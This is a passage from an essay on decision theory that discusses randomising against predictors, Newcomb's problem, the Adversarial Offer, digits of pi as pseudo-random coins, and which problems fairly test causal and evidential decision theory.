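Animals have similar trouble. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* reports that 13 mice learned to play matching pennies well against a computer, but earned fewer rewards than the best strategy would have earned. A model that combined learning from rewards with habits based on past choices could describe their play. The paper also mentions earlier work in which monkeys, chimpanzees and pigeons departed from the even mixture.

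In earlier experiments that the paper cites, rats first tried to outguess their opponent, but switched to more random behaviour when they faced a strong one. An animal may therefore have something like a coin in its head that it uses when outguessing fails. Such experiments measure the randomness of the choices only against a particular program or statistical test, so someone who could observe the animal's brain might still predict them.

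People also choose more randomly after they lose. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* found this in a game between a "fox" and a "rabbit". Players with a stronger tendency to do this were less successful against both simulated and real opponents. Choosing at random gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's habits, but the paper calls it a "safe default" because it makes the player harder for a strong opponent to predict.

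Such a default would give the box buyer only limited help. Players in a long game can notice that they keep losing and change their approach, but he may meet the seller only once. If so, the seller also has no earlier rounds to learn from, so she would need records of how he or people like him have chosen before.

### Whether the predictor and the coin can coexist

Some critics object that a problem can't contain both a nearly perfect predictor and a perfect coin. If Alice chooses by a coin that nobody can predict, nobody can predict her choice with 99 per cent accuracy. If the predictor can foresee the coin, they argue, the coin changes nothing, because "she will toss and then take one box" just describes someone who takes one box.

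The objection is correct about a predictor who is supposed to be 99 per cent accurate for every person, whatever method that person uses. It doesn't apply to a predictor with an overall record of 99 per cent. Suppose a share t of choosers toss fair coins that she can't foresee, and she is right about the others with probability a. Her overall accuracy is then

(1 − t)a + t/2.

If she is always right about people who don't toss a coin and right half the time about people who do, she can be right 99 per cent of the time overall even if 2 per cent of people toss. She can be right 75 per cent of the time even if half of people toss. But the overall figure doesn't apply to someone who knows that he is about to toss a coin.

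The contradiction also disappears if the predictor foresees which procedure a person will use to decide, but not its result. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such a seller when they give the buyer an unpredictable coin, and Death in Ahmed's story has the same limit.

A decision problem that includes a coin toss has to specify how accurately the predictor foresees both the decision to toss and the result, and what she does when she expects a toss. She might guess which box the coin will select, fill neither box, or fill each with some probability, and the value of tossing depends on which she does. The critics are right that "99 per cent accurate" doesn't settle any of this.

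Knowing how the predictor works can help fill in the missing figures. Neal describes one who sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduates, and looks up what others in the same category have chosen. She may learn that people in one category often toss coins, but she can't learn from the records how the next coin will land. She can still be accurate enough to make causal and evidential theorists disagree, since their disagreement in Newcomb's problem requires accuracy only a little above 50 per cent.

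### Simulating the person and the coin

Neal thinks that a predictor who is right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have to simulate a person's thoughts in detail. Some people's choices depend on accidents, such as whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks while they are doing a sum. The simulation would therefore have to include the room the person is in and any coin tossed there.

It would also have to reproduce any mental tricks you use to randomise. Neal's example is taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. This works like a coin for you, but an accurate simulation of your thoughts will do the same sum.

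It may be impossible to simulate a person perfectly. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a predictor could in principle make an atom-by-atom copy of any physical agent who chooses deterministically, and use it to foresee the agent's choice. Neal replies that, according to quantum physics, nobody can copy a person's complete state without disturbing it. A less exact copy might still choose the same way if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal suspects that for some people the copy would often choose differently. These doubts don't apply to a computer program in an artificial environment.

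Neal applies the idea that a causal theorist might herself be a simulation to Newcomb's problem, again with an even chance that she is real. If she is real, taking only one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the box. The average causal benefit is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

so CDT and EDT both tell her to take one box. Coins don't yet play any part.

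They do when the predictor's simulations are unreliable. Suppose the being runs three and puts in the million if at least two of them take one box. The real chooser and the simulations all use a coin that selects "take both boxes" with a small probability t, and the four coins land independently. A toss that selects both boxes gains the real chooser $1,000. The million disappears only if at least two simulated tosses go the same way, which has a probability of about 3t². Her average gain over always taking one box is therefore about

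$1,000t − $3,000,000t².

This is highest when t is 1/6,000, where the gain is about eight cents. She should take one box 5,999 times in 6,000 and both boxes otherwise.

The gain is so small because the million is 1,000 times the sum in the other box. If the transparent box held $100,000, the best t would be about 1.7 per cent, and randomising would gain her about $840. Neal uses the eight-cent gain to argue against treating the real chooser and the simulations as one person who must make a single choice. If they always acted alike, randomising could only lose her money.

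CDT can also support this plan from the point of view of the person deciding. If she might be any of the four, she gives herself a one in four chance of being real. At the best odds, the $1,000 she would gain by taking both boxes if she is real exactly balances the risk of losing the million if she is simulated, so the plan is ratifiable.

As with the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all this works only if the simulated coins land independently of the real one. A being that simulates coins only roughly can therefore know how she will decide but not what she will do.

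### Betting on digits of pi

A rule that leaves nothing to chance can still produce numbers that a reasoner can't predict, such as the digits of π. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) imagine a choice between two options. The first pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the second pays 0.6 for certain.

Standard theories of rational choice assume that a person knows every mathematical truth, so under them she should work out the digit and take the first option if it is 1. But probably nobody can compute such a remote digit. A person who can't predict it better than chance should presumably value the first option at ½ and take the 0.6.

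Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory that gives this advice to an agent who faces a long series of such choices. The agent considers many simple rules, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. It must keep testing any rule that continues to promise more than the agent expects to earn, unless the rule's rewards fall short of its promises. The agent also must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run.

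Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a new remote digit of π and a known sum. One rule is to take the digit and expect slightly less than ½. If the agent can't tell in advance which digits will be 1, the digits it tests average ½. This is more than the rule predicts, so the agent can't keep rejecting the rule. In the long run, the agent therefore takes the digit when the known sum is below ½ and the sum when it is above ½.

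The agent treats a pseudo-random payoff as it would a fair coin. In the theorem behind this, a series counts as random if no efficient method of picking rounds in advance would find a set with a different average. However, the theory describes what the agent eventually learns, not how it should place its first bet, and nobody has proved that the digits of π are this hard to predict.

The same paper uses a simpler version of the seller's boxes, called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, to show that knowing everything can be a problem. A program chooses between a safe option, which pays ½, and a risky one. The risky option pays 1 if the program chooses the safe option when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

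Suppose the program uses no coin, knows every fact about itself and always takes the option it knows is worth more. If it knows it will choose the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so it chooses the risky one. If it knows it will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it chooses the safe one. Either way, its choice contradicts what it knows, so no such program can exist.

The limited learner avoids this contradiction because it doesn't have to work out what a rejected option would have yielded. Following the rule "take the safe option and expect ½" always yields the expected ½. The risky option yields 0 every time the learner takes it. In the long run, the learner almost always takes the safe option and averages ½ a round.

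A coin would make it possible to do better. Suppose the program takes the risky option with probability p, and a separate run of the program, with its own independent coin, determines what that option pays. The average reward is then

½(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = ½ + ½p − p².

The program's expected reward is highest at p = ¼, where it is 0.5625. If the second run used the same seed, both runs would always make the same choice, and the risky option would give no reward whenever the program took it. The expected reward would then be ½(1 − p), so any use of the coin would lower it.

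Many theories of learning would require the program to toss a coin, because they require agents to minimise regret. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best single option. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a program without a coin has regret whichever option it chooses. With independent coins, it can remove the regret by setting p to ½, because the risky option is then worth ½ on average, the same as the safe one. But it would earn only ½ a round, which is less than at p = ¼ and no more than by always playing safe. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality requires an agent to randomise to minimise regret, partly because doing so can lower its actual rewards.

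The result about digits of π concerns what the agent itself can predict. Someone who wants to use the digits as a coin must also consider what the other party can predict. Suppose a buyer chooses between boxes B1 and B2 by a digit that would take him a week to compute, and he arranges to learn it only when he buys. To him, the digit is as good as a fair toss. But if the seller knows which digit he will use and has a faster computer, she can compute it before she fills the boxes, and he will pay a dollar for an empty one.

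## Whether such cases should count in judging a decision theory

Few people will ever use a remote digit of π to choose a box, so a causal decision theorist might say that the dollar he would lose that way doesn't matter. He could mean that nobody can build such a problem, that hardly anyone faces one, or that rare problems are no evidence about which theory is right, and each objection needs its own answer.

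Kokotajlo thought that people face decisions without an unpredictable coin every day, but seldom when much depends on having one. He expected that some important future decisions would have to be made without one, by people or by the artificial agents that succeed them. He also thought that if one decision theory does better than another in some class of cases, that counts in its favour, however unusual the cases are. The commenter who had pointed out that a phone supplies random numbers almost anywhere thought the relevance of such cases depended on whether one cares more about abstract theory or about practical decisions.

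### Whether anyone could build one

Everyone accepts that people sometimes have no time to toss a coin, but critics doubt that the predictor is realistic. Ahmed has used Death in Damascus against causal decision theory (CDT), yet he wrote in 2014 that Newcomb's problem is science fiction and that no real person has faced it or ever will. The predictor he was discussing is right only nine times in ten. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything the story seems to require. José Luis Bermúdez later challenged people who take the problem seriously to describe a case in full, including how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it needs.

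Neal responds to the challenge with the predictor who sorts people into groups and looks up what each group has chosen before. In one example, four people in five belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. The predictor expects one box from everyone in the smaller group and from 13.9 per cent of the larger one, chosen at random. She then predicts correctly for 77 per cent of the people who take one box and the same share of those who take both. With the usual prizes, someone who takes one box should expect $770,000 and someone who takes both $231,000, so evidential decision theory (EDT) and CDT disagree.

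To find out how people choose, the predictor has to deceive some of them. She tells a trial group that they face the real problem, and she might bribe others to say that she predicted them correctly. If the groups are too alike for the accuracy she claimed, she starts again with a lower figure, and repeats this until her claim matches her performance. She can then run the problem with true figures.

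The people who face the problem mustn't know too much about the predictor's method. Suppose she asks a philosophy student only what he studies, and he knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. Before he chooses, he can work out that the opaque box is probably empty. His choice then gives him no further evidence about what is in it, so he should take both even according to EDT.

There is slight evidence that such predictions would work. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers to Prisoner's Dilemma problems, and that it was usually right. Sixty-five per cent took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70 per cent of the choices. They tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to find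 it, so it would probably do worse with new ones. One box held 20 points and the other 250 or nothing, so EDT favours taking one box at any accuracy above 54 per cent.

Neal built his cases to defend CDT. He hopes that people who can see how an ordinary predictor works will find it obvious that they should take both boxes. An evidential theorist can reply that 77 per cent of the people who take one box leave with a million dollars. The example makes it plausible that such a problem could exist, but both sides can keep their answers to it.

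Neal also thinks nobody is likely to set one up, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. In the example above, the predictor would give away an average of about $312,000 per participant. The seller in the Adversarial Offer has an easier task, because she needs only a slight edge in guessing which of two boxes a buyer will take to make a profit. People already play rock-paper-scissors against a program with that kind of edge.

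### When an opponent's ignorance is enough

Many game theorists read a mixed strategy as Gibbard suggested, as a statement about what the other player believes, so game theory may not require coin flips as often as it seems to. Robert Aumann took this position in 1987. On this reading, Ann may have already settled on heads, but Bob doesn't know that and gives heads a probability of ½.

John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how Bob's belief can be accurate even though nobody tosses a coin. Suppose Ann's mood always slightly favours one side of her penny. Her mood adds m to the value of playing heads, where m is equally likely to be any number from −0.01 to 0.01. Bob has moods of the same kind, and neither player can see the other's mood.

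If Bob is equally likely to play heads or tails, heads is worth m to Ann and tails is worth 0, so she strictly prefers to play heads when m is positive and tails when it is negative. Bob can't see m, so as far as he knows Ann is equally likely to play either side, and he follows his own mood too. Each player therefore faces the even odds that the equilibrium requires, though neither flips a coin to decide. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost every game can arise in this way, as the private differences shrink towards zero.

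This makes CDT's indifference to coins much less strange. Ann doesn't need to toss her penny against an ordinary opponent, because his ignorance of what she will choose protects her as well as a coin would.

Against an opponent who can predict her, it doesn't. Suppose Bob can tell which way Ann's mood leans with probability r. He plays the opposite of what he expects from her, so she averages

1 − 2r,

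plus the tiny amount that her moods are worth. That is 0 if he is only guessing, −0.2 if he is right six times in ten, and −1 if he is always right. A coin that he can't predict would bring her average back to 0. It doesn't help her to call the mixture a belief, because the belief has to be Bob's and he no longer holds it. He expects the side she is about to play.

In a 1991 review of the interpretations of game theory, Ariel Rubinstein pointed out a drawback of this reading. If a mixed equilibrium is only a set of beliefs, Ann can't use it to choose between heads and tails, since both are consistent with it. She needs a way to make that choice when she faces a predictor.

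A person therefore needs a coin only against an opponent who can predict her better than chance and would use the prediction against her. In many such cases a phone is enough, as the commenter thought. Someone who takes up Christiano's bet in a café can ask for ten seconds and look up a random number. She can't do that while returning a serve, and it won't help if her opponent knows the phone's seed. Kokotajlo and the commenter can both be right about how often people lack a usable coin, because it happens often but seldom matters much.

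Some participants in these discussions go further than Kokotajlo and say that prediction is a normal part of social life. People decide whether to hire, lend or confide by guessing how someone will behave. That is true, but a person who lets others down usually damages her reputation or ends up in court, and CDT counts these effects like any others. The theories disagree only where her act is linked to what other people do in some way other than by causing it.

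### When rarity depends on the chooser

How rare a problem is can depend on which theories people follow. Someone who never expects to face Newcomb's problem might keep using CDT even if she thinks it gives the wrong answer there, because the mistake will never cost her anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this excuse is much weaker for their own offer. The being in Newcomb's problem gives at least $1,000 to everyone who takes both boxes and gets nothing back, so nobody gains by setting up the problem. The seller in their offer gains 25 cents on average from each causal decision theorist she finds, so the more people follow CDT, the more reason she has to make the offer.

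Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the best defence of CDT would be to show that its followers never meet such a seller, even though she has a motive to find them. A causal decision theorist who has never met one has only weak evidence for this, because few people follow CDT strictly enough to be worth a seller's time. Someone who designs a machine to follow CDT can't rely on sellers staying away for that reason.

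### Future decisions with high stakes

Kokotajlo's argument about the future depends on the size of the stakes. A decision that has one chance in 10,000 of arising, with $100 million at stake, matters as much on average as one that is sure to arise with $10,000 at stake. His example is acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each expects the other to reason the same way.

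His comments give no estimate of how likely these decisions are. The argument needs one, since a person could defend almost any rule by imagining a future in which a great deal depends on it.

Artificial agents may also be able to randomise more easily than people can. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that such agents can arguably almost always randomise independently in practice. To predict the result, an opponent would need a copy of the agent's program, the exact state of the machine and the exact content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. Randomising takes people some effort, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that their theory, like competing theories, doesn't apply directly to people.

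They still refuse to assume that the agent has a coin. They think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent may face, and they can imagine an agent with no independent source of randomness. They would find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on the fact that such situations are currently rare or unimportant.

Their concession weakens the argument from future stakes wherever an agent wants to be unpredictable. The concession matters much less in acausal trade, because each party has to work out what the other will do. If one party deals only with agents whose actions it can predict, the other gains nothing from a private coin.

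Even with a coin, an agent still needs a standard for using it well. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes the first option with probability p. The first option pays ¼ + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more than the first. The agent's average reward is

¼ + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4,

which rises steadily from ¼ when p is 0 to ¾ when p is 1. But its regret, measured against always taking the second option, is p²/4. An agent that minimises regret therefore sets p to 0 and gets the lowest reward available. Having a coin doesn't settle whether to aim for the larger reward or the smaller regret, which is much like the original disagreement about taking one box or two.

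### Why no theory wins everywhere

Kokotajlo thinks that doing better in any class of cases counts in a theory's favour. If so, every theory can have something in its favour, because anyone with money to give away can reward people just for following that theory.

An obvious remedy is to ignore problems that reward people for the theory they follow and keep those that reward them for what they do or are predicted to do. Newcomb's problem passes this test, because the predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects someone to take just that box, whatever theory she follows.

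However, this remedy doesn't stop someone from designing a problem against a particular theory. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct such a problem for any theory X. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The chooser knows all this and may take either box, but not both.

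If X requires its followers to take the transparent box, they get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X requires them to take the opaque box, they get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent one gets $1,000. If X permits a coin toss, the opaque box is empty, so a follower who tosses a fair coin averages $500 when she could have had $1,000 for certain.

The person who fills these boxes only has to work out what X advises. He doesn't need to predict the chooser or know which theory she follows. Two people who take the same box get the same amount, whatever their reasons. If X's advice depends on the chooser's initial beliefs, the person filling the boxes can take those beliefs into account. Adding a special clause to X for this problem doesn't help, because the same method produces a new problem for the amended theory.

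A defender of X might say that its followers chose correctly although they got less. If X had told them to take the opaque box, they would have got nothing. But the people who took the opaque box and found $2,000 don't seem to have chosen wrongly. The right choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of that.

Another reply is that the two groups didn't really face the same problem. They had the same information about the boxes, but if they knew which theories they followed, they expected to choose differently and so had different beliefs. Skalse thinks this reply may succeed, but it would also apply to Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist who knows she will take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, while an evidential theorist who knows he will take one expects it to be full. If people with different beliefs face different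 problems, we can't judge the two theories by comparing what these people win.

### Which problems make a fair test

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could have kept his money, so his loss doesn't depend on a comparison with another person. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore treat a voluntary loss as more serious than a missed gain. No decision theory lets its followers win every prize that someone might offer, but a theory can require them to keep their money when every purchase loses on average.

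A small gift blurs this distinction. If the seller paid every buyer a dollar for turning up, a causal decision theorist would leave 75 cents richer on average instead of 25 cents poorer. His choice would be no wiser than before, since he could have kept the whole dollar by not buying. But the seller would now lose money and have no reason to make the offer. So the better argument for giving voluntary losses extra weight is that other people can profit by arranging them.

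Avoiding losses can't be the only standard, because a person who refuses every offer never loses anything. She would refuse the seller's boxes even if she had an unpredictable coin, and so miss an average gain of at least 50 cents.

This standard could count against evidential decision theory too. The honest predictor who writes to people about termites collects $1,000 from every evidential theorist whose house is sound. A person who would never pay gets no letter if her house is sound, and her house is no more likely to have termites than an evidential theorist's. The predictor therefore has a motive to seek out evidential theorists, just as the seller has a motive to seek out causal ones. Conitzer has also published a Dutch book against evidential theorists, based on a puzzle about memory loss. One participant in a LessWrong discussion expected some clever bookmaker to exploit any powerful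 AI that stuck to CDT, but thought the same was arguably true of every other theory proposed so far.

*Functional Decision Theory* tests its three theories only on people who understand the situation they are in. Someone who thinks she is playing checkers when the game is chess will play badly, but that shows little about how well she makes decisions. The same goes for a gambler who loses because she doesn't know that her opponent has the seed of her phone's random number generator. Her loss counts against her theory only if she had reason to think he could predict the phone's output and her theory still recommended using it.

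This condition also rules out a common defence of CDT. A sensible person might suspect a trick if a stranger claimed to have filled a box by predicting her choice. For example, a mechanism might empty the box if she reaches for both boxes. Her choice would then affect what is in the box, and CDT would tell her to take only that box. This advice may be good, but it applies to a different problem from Newcomb's.

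It seems reasonable to count only problems that someone could actually set up. This would exclude perfect predictors, but most of the disagreement would remain, since the seller needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. It wouldn't exclude Skalse's boxes, because anyone who can work out a theory's advice could fill them.

The critic on LessWrong who objected to punishing coin flips admitted that he drew the line between fair and unfair problems partly by mathematical taste. He wanted to set aside problems that don't lead to interesting theory. Kokotajlo replied that predicting whether someone will randomise leads to plenty of interesting theory. Taste can help a mathematician choose what to study, but it doesn't help a buyer who has met the seller decide whether to pay.

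By these standards, the Adversarial Offer is a better test than either Newcomb's problem or Skalse's. The buyer's payoff depends on what he does and what the seller predicted, and the predictions need to be only modestly accurate. The buyer knows the rules and can decline to buy, and the seller profits if he buys.

### Testing a car underwater

A causal decision theorist can grant all this and still say that his theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this defence to a complaint about testing a car underwater. The defence deserves consideration, because every useful rule has conditions of use. A car that floods in a lake may still be excellent for a driver who stays on the road. Similarly, a person might use CDT for nearly everything, because it is simple and matches her ordinary sense of what she can change, and treat predictors as an exception.

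The comparison helps CDT less than it seems to. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, CDT, EDT and functional decision theory give the same advice when a person's act is linked to the rest of the world only through its effects, so such cases give no reason to prefer one theory to another. The theories disagree only where there are other links, as in Newcomb's problem, which supporters of CDT have long used to show its advantage over EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that their case, in which a seller offers boxes, closely resembles Newcomb's problem. A defender of CDT who excludes their case but keeps Newcomb's has to explain why the two should be treated differently.

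He could also give up Newcomb's problem and rely on cases without a predictor, such as Gibbard's smoker, whose choice is evidence about her genes. But then he needs a reason why CDT should cover a choice linked to a gene but not one linked to a forecast. In both cases, the choice is evidence about something the chooser can't change.

Some causal decision theorists insist instead that a person can always randomise, and can even hide that he is doing so. The decision to randomise is as predictable as any other, so Oesterheld and Conitzer think these theorists might as well say that problems like Newcomb's are impossible or irrelevant.

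A person who accepts the limit also has to recognise when she has reached it. The seller's edge may be only one or two percentage points, and a buyer couldn't detect it from the boxes. The buyer in the original offer knows how good the seller is, but many people who take a friendly bet on rock-paper-scissors don't know how predictable they are.

Predictable agents still have to choose, even if CDT isn't meant for them. For example, people who can run a copy of a computer program can find out what it will do, and its designer has to decide how it should respond to them. Oesterheld and Conitzer would therefore want a theory that gives good advice to such agents in a wide range of situations. If one theory agreed with CDT in the cases CDT is meant for and also worked for predictable agents, an agent who only ever faced the first kind of case would lose nothing by choosing it.
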